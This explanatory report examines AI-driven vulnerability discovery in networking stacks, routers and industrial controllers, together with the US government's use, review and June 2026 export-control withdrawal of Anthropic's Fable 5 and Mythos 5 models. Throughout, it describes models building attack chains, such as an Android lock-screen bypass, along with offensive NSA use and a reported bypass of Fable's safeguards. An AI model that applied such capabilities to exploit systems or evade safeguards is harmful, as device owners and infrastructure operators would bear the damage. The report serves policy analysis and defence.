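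### Ninety-nine flaws in ten networking components

Forescout examined ten TCP/IP stacks, the components that let devices communicate over a network. Many manufacturers use a stack made by someone else, so a flaw in one stack can end up in a medical monitor, a network switch and a factory controller. Forescout had examined seven of the ten in an earlier investigation, according to Geller (2026) in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*.

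The team used Anthropic's generally available Claude models and existing security tools. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* describes the procedure. Ordinary code scanners first applied 32 rules to flag suspicious patterns, such as copying more data than a slot in memory can hold, which was the error in our invented router. AI agents then judged whether an attacker could reach and exploit each suspect piece of code. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the flaw, and researchers guided it where needed.

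The system produced 362 findings, or 312 without duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99 as real flaws, of which 66 were new. About half of the new flaws were of high or critical severity. The team reported 54 of the new flaws to developers and maintainers because it believed they still affected the latest versions. The other 12 apparently affect only older versions, which devices in use may still run.

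Automated analysis took about 10 hours and validation about 80. The models cost between $1,200 and $2,300 in total, or $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw. At any likely wage, the 80 hours of validation cost more than the models. News reports also quote $2.58 per finding, but that figure covers only the automated code inspection and counts all 362 findings, including false alarms.

### What the comparison leaves out

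Forescout compares these 90 hours with roughly nine months of manual code analysis during its Project Memoria in 2020 and 2021. The comparison overstates the time saved, because it excludes the work of building the system and because the 32 rules came partly from records of earlier investigations. An attacker without that experience would need longer, but would have to find only one usable flaw.

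Even with this help, the system rediscovered only 33 of 82 known flaws. It did best on memory errors in code that handles network traffic, and worse on design mistakes, such as supposedly random numbers that an attacker can predict. A maker therefore can't conclude that its stack is safe when such a search finds nothing.

The work is also harder without source code, because the tools have to reconstruct the program from its compiled form and they make mistakes. Working this way cost about six times as much and took twice as long, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours*. Testing a suspected flaw can be awkward too, because a device's built-in software, or firmware, depends on particular hardware. Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* explains that tools that imitate the hardware need extensive manual setup.

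Finite State, another security company, spent six months using AI to analyze 35 firmware images from routers, industrial controllers and car electronics. It demonstrated 68 of the 802 suspected flaws that would let an attacker inject commands or code. Some of the others may be real, but the manufacturers would have to check.

Forescout's chief executive, Barry Mainz, concluded that "containing risk, rather than patching, must be the priority". His company has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells products that identify the devices on a network and help contain the danger from them, but he is right about devices that will never get a patch. Forescout has joined Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, so the same models might refuse more requests from a member of the public who repeated the study.

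### Who can repair a phone, a router or a controller

| | Phone | Home router | Factory or building controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the source code | Apple for the iPhone. Google and the phone's maker for Android, part of which is open | The router company, plus the open-source projects it borrows from | The maker, plus the suppliers of components inside it |
| Who can send a repair | Apple, Google or the phone's maker, over the internet | The router company, or sometimes the internet provider. The owner may have to start the update | The maker releases it, and the operator's engineers install it, often during a planned stoppage |
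| Time in use | Usually several years | Often until it breaks | Sometimes decades |
| If the maker closes | The owner will probably replace the phone before long | The owner may never notice | The operator has to isolate the controller or replace expensive equipment |

On 27 October Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presented five attacks built by an unreleased research model. One bypassed the lock screen of an Android phone. According to Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, the model combined weaknesses in Android's open-source code with others in Google Play services, which is closed-source, and tested the attack on a Pixel 9. A thief could have used it to copy a phone's photos without unlocking the phone.

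Anthropic says Google has since addressed the problem. Google makes the Pixel and controls both pieces of software, so it didn't have to wait for another company. Owners of other Android phones may wait longer for any part of the fix that changes Android itself, because their phone's maker has to pass it on.

Apple controls even more of its product. OpenAI and Calif, the firm that audited PHP, used GPT-6 Cyber to find about 35 flaws across Apple's devices, some of which could in theory have let a malicious website take over an iPhone. Calif says Apple fixed many of the flaws as soon as it learned of them, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find about 35 flaws in Apple devices* (2026).

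Forescout used AI to find four new flaws in OpenNDS, an open-source component that some routers use to show a login page on public wifi. Its specialists had missed one of the four in earlier manual work. As with our invented router, the OpenNDS developers' fix has to go through each router company before it reaches owners. Outsiders can't easily track the fix after it leaves the developers, because owners seldom know whether their router contains OpenNDS.

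The same delay affects equipment with professional administrators. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. Anthropic helped patch the flaw but expects the fix could take months to reach machines in use. Routers and switches inside organisations already have an average of 32 known flaws each, according to Forescout figures reported in Help Net Security's *The devices winning the race to get hacked in 2026* (2026).

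Patching industrial equipment involves another step. After Forescout's study, Siemens identified affected building controllers in three product lines, APOGEE, Desigo and TALON. Several of the stack projects have issued fixes, and other device makers are still investigating. A hospital with one of these controllers has to wait for the stack's developer to fix the flaw, then for Siemens to test and release an update, and then for a convenient day to install it.

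Many makers in this position have said nothing publicly. Forescout's *Project Memoria* counts more than 500 affected companies but only 81 public advisories. Two years after the first disclosures, the number of exposed devices with vulnerable stacks had fallen in some cases and risen in others, according to CIO World Asia's *Industrial device vulnerabilities increase by 50 in some cases* (2022). CISA published advisories for only 22 percent of the industrial flaws disclosed in 2025, down from 58 percent a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities Hit Record Highs*.

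### Devices without a maker

Forescout's study included the firmware of a wireless access point whose maker had gone out of business. The system found seven flaws specific to that device, including an administrator login that nobody can change and a memory error in the function that loads new firmware. Coordinated disclosure can't work here because there is no maker to tell. A public warning would reach attackers as well as owners, and owners can do little except unplug the device or cut it off from the rest of their network.

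A maker can also stop supporting a device while staying in business. In 2018 the security company Bitdefender drew attention to two flaws in a converter made by Lantech, and Lantech ended support without supplying a patch. Computer Weekly's *Seriell-zu-IP-Konverter als Sicherheitsrisiko für IT und OT* explains that such converters connect machines with no modern network socket, some 20 or 30 years old, to today's networks. In an electricity substation they pass readings from protective equipment to the control room. Operators buy them because replacing the old machine is often too expensive or technically impossible. Forescout estimates that there are more than ten million worldwide, and a search found nearly 20,000 that anyone could reach from the internet.

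Operators can protect these devices without the maker's help by placing them in a closely controlled part of the network and switching off services they don't need, such as the old remote-login system Telnet. But they first have to know the devices are there.

### Whose code gets searched first

In April, Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google and Cisco among its Glasswing partners but no specialist maker of industrial controllers, though the unnamed members that joined in June may include some. For its October research, Anthropic again chose very widely used software with well-staffed owners: Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Google assigned CVE numbers to 62 of the Chrome flaws and has patched them.

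There is a good case for this order, because searching Chrome for flaws protects a vast number of people within weeks, while searching an abandoned controller produces a list of flaws that nobody will repair. Nozomi Networks' *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever* argues that Glasswing suits office computing, where participants can act on what they find, better than industrial systems, where they first need to know what a machine does and what might fail with it. Nozomi sells security for industrial systems, but the point is sound. Attackers have no reason to follow the same order, though, because slow repairs make controllers more rewarding for them to search.

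Shared components are a partial remedy, since fixing a flaw in EDK II or a TCP/IP stack can eventually protect devices whose makers never looked for flaws. Security firms such as Forescout also look for flaws in industrial devices on their own initiative.

### What small operators lack

At a panel in June 2026, Vaibhav Garg of Comcast, a very large internet provider, said that to benefit from a model, a company has to run it, check the findings, decide which matter most and install patches at scale, and that many organisations can't. Rural and small telecom providers have the greatest difficulty, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026). Jay Harmon, a consultant on the same panel, worried about how quickly attackers would find and exploit flaws at such companies. Both men were describing small operators from outside,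 so this is weaker evidence than a survey of those operators would be.

At a rural telephone company with two technicians, the 80 hours of validation in Forescout's figures would take both of them a full week, during which nobody would repair lines. They would also need specialist skills in embedded software. If they confirmed a flaw in their switching equipment, they would still have to report it to the manufacturer and wait for a fix like any other customer.

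Power companies have money and engineers that a rural provider lacks, but they can't always patch when they want to. POWER magazine explains that patches in substations and power stations often need a planned outage, coordination with the supplier and a regulator's approval, so patching a known flaw takes months or years.

The manufacturers may be short of people too. In Security Today's *AI Threatens to Overwhelm Device Manufacturers With Vulnerability Data* (2026), the security firm ONEKEY warns that there will be more findings than the available staff can assess, and it proposes automated screening. Daniel dos Santos, who runs research at Forescout, said in ITPro's *Brace yourselves for a vulnerability explosion, Forescout warns* that confirming a flaw and giving it a CVE number can already take about three months. He said he didn't know whether many more reports would speed manufacturers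 up or slow them down.

### Depending on a model and depending on a maker

An operator that relies on one AI developer to find flaws usually has alternatives. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes finding an unreported flaw in a widely used media component with open-source tools and the commercially available Claude Opus 4.6, then moving the work to another developer's model. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that by June some open models were finding flaws about as well as the restricted ones. The newest restricted models mainly save time on some tasks. According to Mediasat, GPT-6 Cyber works twice as fast as OpenAI's older GPT-6.1 Sol but costs about 17 times as much to find the same number of flaws. The alternatives are weaker for long chains of attack like the one on the Pixel, which required an unreleased model.

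Operators can often get repairs only from a device's maker. For most controllers, only the maker has the complete source code, and many devices accept only updates that carry the maker's digital signature. If Siemens is slow to patch a hospital's controller, the hospital can't get the patch from a competitor. By the test used earlier, this is the more serious of the two dependences, and it existed long before Mythos.

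Wider access to models would therefore do little for a water company whose pump controller will get no patch. Forescout's advice to buyers would help more, though only with the company's next controller, which may stay in use until the 2040s. Forescout recommends that buyers require suppliers to state how long they will support a device, list its components and show that they keep testing it.

AI developers can still affect how long that controller is exposed. Once a stack's developer publishes a patch, an attacker with a capable model can work backwards from it to an attack within hours, while the controller's owner may wait a year for the same patch. Disclosure deadlines make this worse if they allow time only for the stack developer's repair. Under its rule for 2027, Anthropic could publish a serious flaw in a networking stack 30 days after reporting it, when Siemens might have barely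 started its repair even if the stack's developer had finished.

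## The United States government as a user and reviewer of the models

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian agency that helps American hospitals, banks and power companies defend their networks. A hospital facing a year's wait for a controller patch, for example, can ask CISA how to protect the device in the meantime. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which mainly spies on foreign communications, but not CISA.

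### Which agencies had Mythos

Anthropic had told CISA what the model could do, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was reportedly testing it. Axios could not establish whether upheaval at CISA had delayed the agency's access. Infrastructure companies' security teams often ask CISA which threats to deal with first, so for some weeks CISA was advising banks about a model it was not using itself, although JPMorganChase was using it.

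CISA had the model by early July. *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which three people familiar with the work said that CISA was searching government code for flaws. *Lecsapott a veszélyesnek ítélt AI az amerikai kormányzati rendszer gyenge pontjaira* (Infostart, 2026) adds that the search was done by a CISA team that simulates attacks on other agencies, and that the team had already found many flaws. CISA and Anthropic did not respond to questions, so the public does not know when access began, how much code the team searched or how serious the flaws were.

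The NSA was using Mythos in April. Its analysts tested the model in a closed environment and were impressed, according to Infostart. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the findings in June. Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing on 11 June that the model broke into "almost all" of the government's classified systems within hours. He was relaying what he said he had heard from the head of the NSA, and he did not say how many systems were tested or what access the model had at the start. The official confirmed that Mythos found flaws, but not that it broke into "almost all" of the systems.

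The agency reportedly also used the model for attack. Axios' *AI companies turn to selective access to rein in hacking threats* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations (breaking into other people's systems). No public information since June establishes what the engineers worked on, what resulted or whether they are still there.

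If the report is right, the arrangement conflicts with Anthropic's work for defenders. A flaw that lets the NSA into a foreign ministry's server is often present in American servers too. Anthropic's policy is to tell the software's maker about flaws, but an engineer who saw one at the NSA would presumably have to keep it secret while the government decided whether to report it.

### The April objection to wider access

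In late April an unnamed official told the Wall Street Journal that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, the White House feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers without slowing the service to the NSA and other federal users. In raising the second objection, the government was acting as a large customer protecting its own access to a scarce supply.

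Five weeks later Anthropic expanded the programme to about 200 organisations anyway. Neither side has explained publicly how they settled the matter. Anthropic may have found more computing power, given assurances, or gone ahead without doing either. On the day of the expansion, President Trump signed an executive order under which the government and AI developers would choose early users together. That would be consistent with a deal, but no public document shows one.

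The official cited no law, and such an objection leaves no decision that anyone can contest. A power company still waiting for access in May could not find out whether Anthropic or the White House had turned it down. The government also had formal powers, and ten days after the order it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its newest models.

### What the order of 2 June says

Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI in May but called off the ceremony after technology executives objected. The June order is narrower than the draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The full text of Executive Order 14409 is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

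Under Section 3, a developer that has nearly finished a model that is very good at finding flaws can ask the government whether it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests and after consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government.

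Every step is voluntary for the developer. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises the government to require a licence or advance permission to release a model. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a company that the government and the developer leave off the list of trusted partners cannot sue under it.

In the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The review can therefore cover a model like Mythos, which never goes to the public without heavy filters. The order sets no minimum period between release to partners and release to the public.

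The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to work out the details with developers. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that they had met the deadline and that the White House would not publish the resulting framework. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

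People who knew of the White House's briefing for companies disclosed some of the framework's contents. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, though one source told her that it defines neither condition clearly. Under the framework, developers should submit a model when it is almost ready to launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's staff may face limits on using it.

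The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. US officials worry most about the Chinese ones, but a voluntary American review would not have delayed their release. American companies that publish their models' weights complain that customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that rules meant to protect the public do not work if only the companies know them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". There is a good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, but it does not apply to the rules on who gets early access and how the government protects a model in its care. A White House official conceded to Axios that the government would not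 necessarily broadcast the rules just because they were unclassified.

The public has also lost a source of information about AI models. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on them while the government put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### Thirty days to sort flaws, and much longer to fix them

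In 30 days, government testers could run a new model over important software, discard duplicate findings and decide which flaws are worst. They could not get many of the flaws repaired in that time, since the PHP repair alone took ten weeks.

This objection is not decisive, because attackers do not get the model on day 31. Under the order, trusted partners get it then, and the public gets it later or never. Nine weeks passed between the first Mythos release and the public launch of Fable 5. The time available for repairs therefore depends mainly on how long the developer waits after the government's review, which the order lets the developer decide.

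A longer government review would also delay access for the partners who can fix vulnerabilities, while attackers kept looking for them with whatever tools they had. It would make more sense to keep the 30-day review and agree on a minimum interval before public release, based on how quickly software makers are patching the most serious vulnerabilities.

### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for flaws

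Section 2(d) of the order required the Treasury to work with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director to form a clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would keep different teams from searching the same code, confirm flaws, decide which to repair first and help distribute patches. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle.

If an engineer at a telephone company finds the missing length check in our invented router component, she can report it through VINCE, a system at Carnegie Mellon University. Software compares her report with others and ranks it, and an analyst at the university's CERT/CC centre decides whether to take it up with the maintainer. Engineers from government and industry then help set priorities and prepare fixes, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A White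 House official told The Record that the administration's clearinghouse would use closed models such as Mythos to search for flaws.

But the engineer can also write directly to the maintainer, as most finders do. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, as saying that coordinating searches only works on "the people inside the tent". She thought the government might at least stop its own agencies from duplicating work. She also warned that CERT/CC had too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. A single store of unpatched flaws, she added, would attract every hostile intelligence service.

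Dan Lorenc of Chainguard, the company that later released the PHP fix early, thought the government could help more with patching than with finding vulnerabilities. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, and it can tell a water company which of this month's patches to install first, or what to do if it cannot install any. That would help the small operators described in the last section more than another search tool would. CISA had done this kind of work for years, so Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor wanted the government to restaff it rather than start again at the Treasury. The Treasury's main qualification for the work is that large banks were among the first users of Mythos.

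Companies also have reasons to hold back their findings. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports doubts about whether enough of them will contribute. A lawyer quoted in American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub* says the biggest risk is handing over sensitive flaws without knowing who will see them. This is a fair worry because the NSA, which takes part in the clearinghouse, collects flaws for its own operations.

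A 2015 law protects companies that share information of this kind, but its protections were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). A White House official told The Record that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without an extension. The clearinghouse was still growing on 28 October, four weeks after that date, when Jay Gazlay, who manages CISA's work on vulnerabilities, said that the platform was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*.

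The administration added two looser arrangements in the autumn. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed an accord calling for internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee at each company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no role for CISA in the task force.

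By December, the government had a working clearinghouse, a secret threshold, an unpublished procedure and several promises from companies, but none of these requires a developer to submit a model or report a flaw.

### A supplier that the Pentagon calls a risk

While the NSA was using Mythos, its parent department, the Pentagon (which now calls itself the Department of War), was trying to shut Anthropic out. The Pentagon had used Claude in military operations since 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Citing national security, the government refused any restrictions, Metz explains in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain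 Risk*.

The Pentagon invoked a rarely used law on supply-chain security and declared Anthropic a risk to national security, according to the legal blog Notice & Comment. It could have wound down its contract with the company in the ordinary way. The government also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. The ban on contractors could have greatly affected the repair of public infrastructure, because Microsoft and Amazon both sell to the Pentagon and belong to Project Glasswing, and they might have had to choose between the two.

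There were two designations under different laws, and Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that it had to challenge them in different courts. The sources for the later rulings in the table are The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) and a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

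| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | 26 March: the court blocked it while the case continued | 8 April: the court declined to suspend it |
| Main ruling | August: unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
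| Latest position | The government had appealed against the March ruling | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim". The judges in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

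The argument has some merit, because an AI developer can control how its product works after the sale, while a company that sells the army a lorry has little such control. The developer decides in training what a model will refuse, and if the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can also change the filters or switch the service off. A commander who relies on the model for planning could find that it refuses a task halfway through an operation.

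But every AI developer has this kind of influence over its models, so the argument cannot explain why Anthropic is a greater risk than OpenAI or Google. Anthropic differed in having openly stated two limits, whereas a supplier that meant to sabotage the Pentagon would have agreed to everything. The government can also reduce this influence by ordinary means, such as running a fixed copy of the model on its own machines. The developer could then no longer alter the model, though the effects of its training would remain. The NSA's closed test environment suggests that such an arrangement is feasible.

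The government's conduct also weakens its case. According to The Next Web, the White House was drafting a way for agencies to get around the designation in April, and by July CISA was using the product to search government code. Some parts of the government thus treated the model as indispensable even though another had treated it as too risky to buy. For a foreign ministry or a power company abroad, the Washington ruling may be the more interesting one, because its reasoning applies equally to their dependence on American developers.

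### Fewer staff and more flaws

CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce by April, according to Axios, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) puts the loss at more than 1,000 employees since the start of the administration. Trump also proposed cutting the agency's budget by up to $707 million, and Congress will decide in December, when current funding runs out. A Democratic staff member of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity said on 2 December that the party's incoming majority would try to reverse cuts and speed up hiring, according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*.

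More funding would take time to help, because a new employee won't have the contacts of the one who left. A rural utility that used to call a particular person at CISA may no longer know whom to call.

The government also supports two public records that defenders everywhere rely on. It pays the non-profit organisation MITRE to run the CVE catalogue, and in April 2025 CISA extended the contract only hours before it would have lapsed. The National Vulnerability Database, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds a severity score and a list of affected products to each CVE record. A hospital's scanning software needs those additions to identify which machines have the flaw. The database fell far behind in adding them in 2024, well before Mythos.

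The number of new records per month roughly tripled between April and November 2026, by Epoch AI's count. A team of analysts that could just keep up in April would have left about two thirds of November's records untouched.

Gazlay of CISA said in October that most flaws "can be safely ignored", and he advised agencies to concentrate on internet-facing systems and on flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. This is sensible advice for a team that cannot install every patch, but it works only if the team knows which flaws affect its systems, and that information goes missing when the database falls behind.

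Installing patches can cause trouble even for a rich agency. In November an internal communications system at the NSA went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the agency had been applying patches for a flaw announced in October, which people had found with a lot of help from AI. Several airlines, banks and Microsoft services had failures around the same time, and some politicians suspected a common cause. The transportation secretary, however, blamed a stoppage of air traffic on a misconfigured router.

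### Could the government judge or replace the companies' findings?

The government can check individual findings, because CISA and the NSA both have staff who can reproduce a reported flaw and judge how severe it is. Gazlay said that he needs to see proof before he tells anybody to act, and that his team had used a frontier model to turn a minor flaw that only crashed a program into one that let an attacker run commands. Officials with the same tool can therefore challenge a developer's severity rating.

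They could not do this for tens of thousands of findings. Stenberg's volunteers sometimes needed two or three hours to check a report that turned out to be false. At that rate, the 37,966 candidates on Anthropic's dashboard in November would keep 50 people busy for about a year. CERT/CC would have to rely on software for most of the checking, probably including software from the companies whose findings it was checking. Checking a sample would be more realistic, and would show whether a developer's claims were roughly right.

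The government could replace one developer with another. More than 100 security specialists told it in June that Anthropic's Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and many of the specialists regularly used other models for the same work. In a national security memorandum signed that month, Trump also directed agencies to prepare to quickly adopt models from several suppliers. If Anthropic cut off CISA now, or the Pentagon forced CISA to stop using Anthropic's models, the agency could move its searches to OpenAI's models within weeks, losing some time and some findings.

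Replacing all of the developers would be harder than replacing one, because these agencies search for software flaws with models that private companies train. Open-weight models would give the government copies that nobody could withdraw, but they would produce weaker results on the hardest tasks. The NSA employed people skilled at finding flaws long before 2026, but it has an interest in keeping some flaws secret, so software makers cannot count on it to report them.

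CAISI is better placed to assess developers' claims publicly because it tests models and does not gather intelligence. It could publish how often a developer's reported flaws turned out to be real without describing any that remain unpatched, but officials would first have to let it publish again.

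## The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The executive order of 2 June let AI developers decide whether to show the government a new model before release. Ten days later the Trump administration imposed export controls, which are compulsory, on two models that Anthropic had already released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that evening. An American hospital with only American staff lost access to Fable 5, although the government had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans.

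### From release to recall in three days

| Date | What happened | Whose decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm in Washington | Both models now need a licence before any foreign national may use them | Commerce Department |
| 12 June, evening | Both models go offline for everyone | Anthropic |
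| 26 June | Mythos 5 may return to more than 100 US institutions | Commerce Department |
| 30 June | The controls end | Commerce Department |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic |

Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and belongs to Project Glasswing. When government officials learned of the finding, they asked Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic did not, an administration official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent the company a letter.

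The letter covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A business account identifies the paying customer but not the person using the model, and many products pass their own customers' questions to the model. Mythos 5 had far fewer users, all at organisations Anthropic knew. But a security team at an American bank might include an engineer from India and another from Britain, and under the letter, allowing them to use the model in New York counted as an export to their home countries.

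### A licence requirement for one company

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most American controls on civilian exports. It usually works from public rules, so a machine-tool maker can look up whether it needs a licence to ship to a given country. Anthropic instead received an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that a transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has fairly regularly sent such letters about specific buyers to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic was the first to cover every foreign national in the world.

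BIS does not need to issue a public rule to do this. The regulation Lutnick cited lets the bureau notify a company individually, according to the text BIS published. American agencies normally have to publish a draft rule, invite comments and defend the final rule in court if someone sues, but Congress exempted export controls from those requirements under *§4821. Administrative procedure* (Justia, 2024). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

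The regulation requires BIS to find an unacceptable risk that the item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but does not require it to show the company its evidence. Lutnick's letter cited this risk, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in Dawn, 2026). The letter gave no supporting facts and did not say what a foreign intelligence service might do with the models. Anthropic had to infer that Amazon's report was probably the cause.

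Anthropic could apply for a licence, but under the regulation officials must start from a presumption of denial. The company negotiated instead, and its technical staff met officials almost every day. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, so the company could hardly keep serving foreign users while it negotiated.

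Customers had even less information, since nobody had written to them. One of them, Legion LegalTech, makes litigation software and has employees in Canada. It sued the government on 23 June, claiming a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). Congress had closed off the ordinary route to court, so the case depended largely on Legion's argument that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, a claim that courts can sometimes still hear. Commerce withdrew the challenged order a week after Legion sued.

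Legion's argument was serious. When someone in Lyon asks Fable a question, the model stays on Anthropic's computers, which send back text. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

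*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) nonetheless finds the government's legal basis plausible. The rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answer that helps someone build a cyberattack might qualify. But the letter restricted the models themselves, regardless of what users asked them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers another defence, that a foreign rival could copy much of a model's skill by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. It finds this unconvincing, since the rules for ordinary software don't treat a finished program as source code merely because an engineer could, with enough time, reconstruct the source code from it.

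Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They requested the technical evidence, the criteria for lifting the controls, and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether Commerce had given public notice and consulted other departments, as another part of the same law requires for emerging technologies. Kessler's July answer to the committee covers the consultation but does not explain the public notice.

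### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Officials gave different reasons. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass made Fable usable as a cyber weapon, and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Lutnick's letter was about foreign military intelligence. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

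The same day, Anthropic replied that the flaws in the report were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published at the end of the month, reports tests in which three less capable models could find the same flaws: Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small, cheap Haiku 4.5.

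Outsiders can't repeat this test, because Amazon's report is not public. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* mentions a security researcher who says she has seen the report. She thinks it describes no real bypass and that the order was disproportionate. Kessler told the House committee that the government makes its own assessments, and pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI's public reports are paused, so this is only Anthropic's account of their findings.

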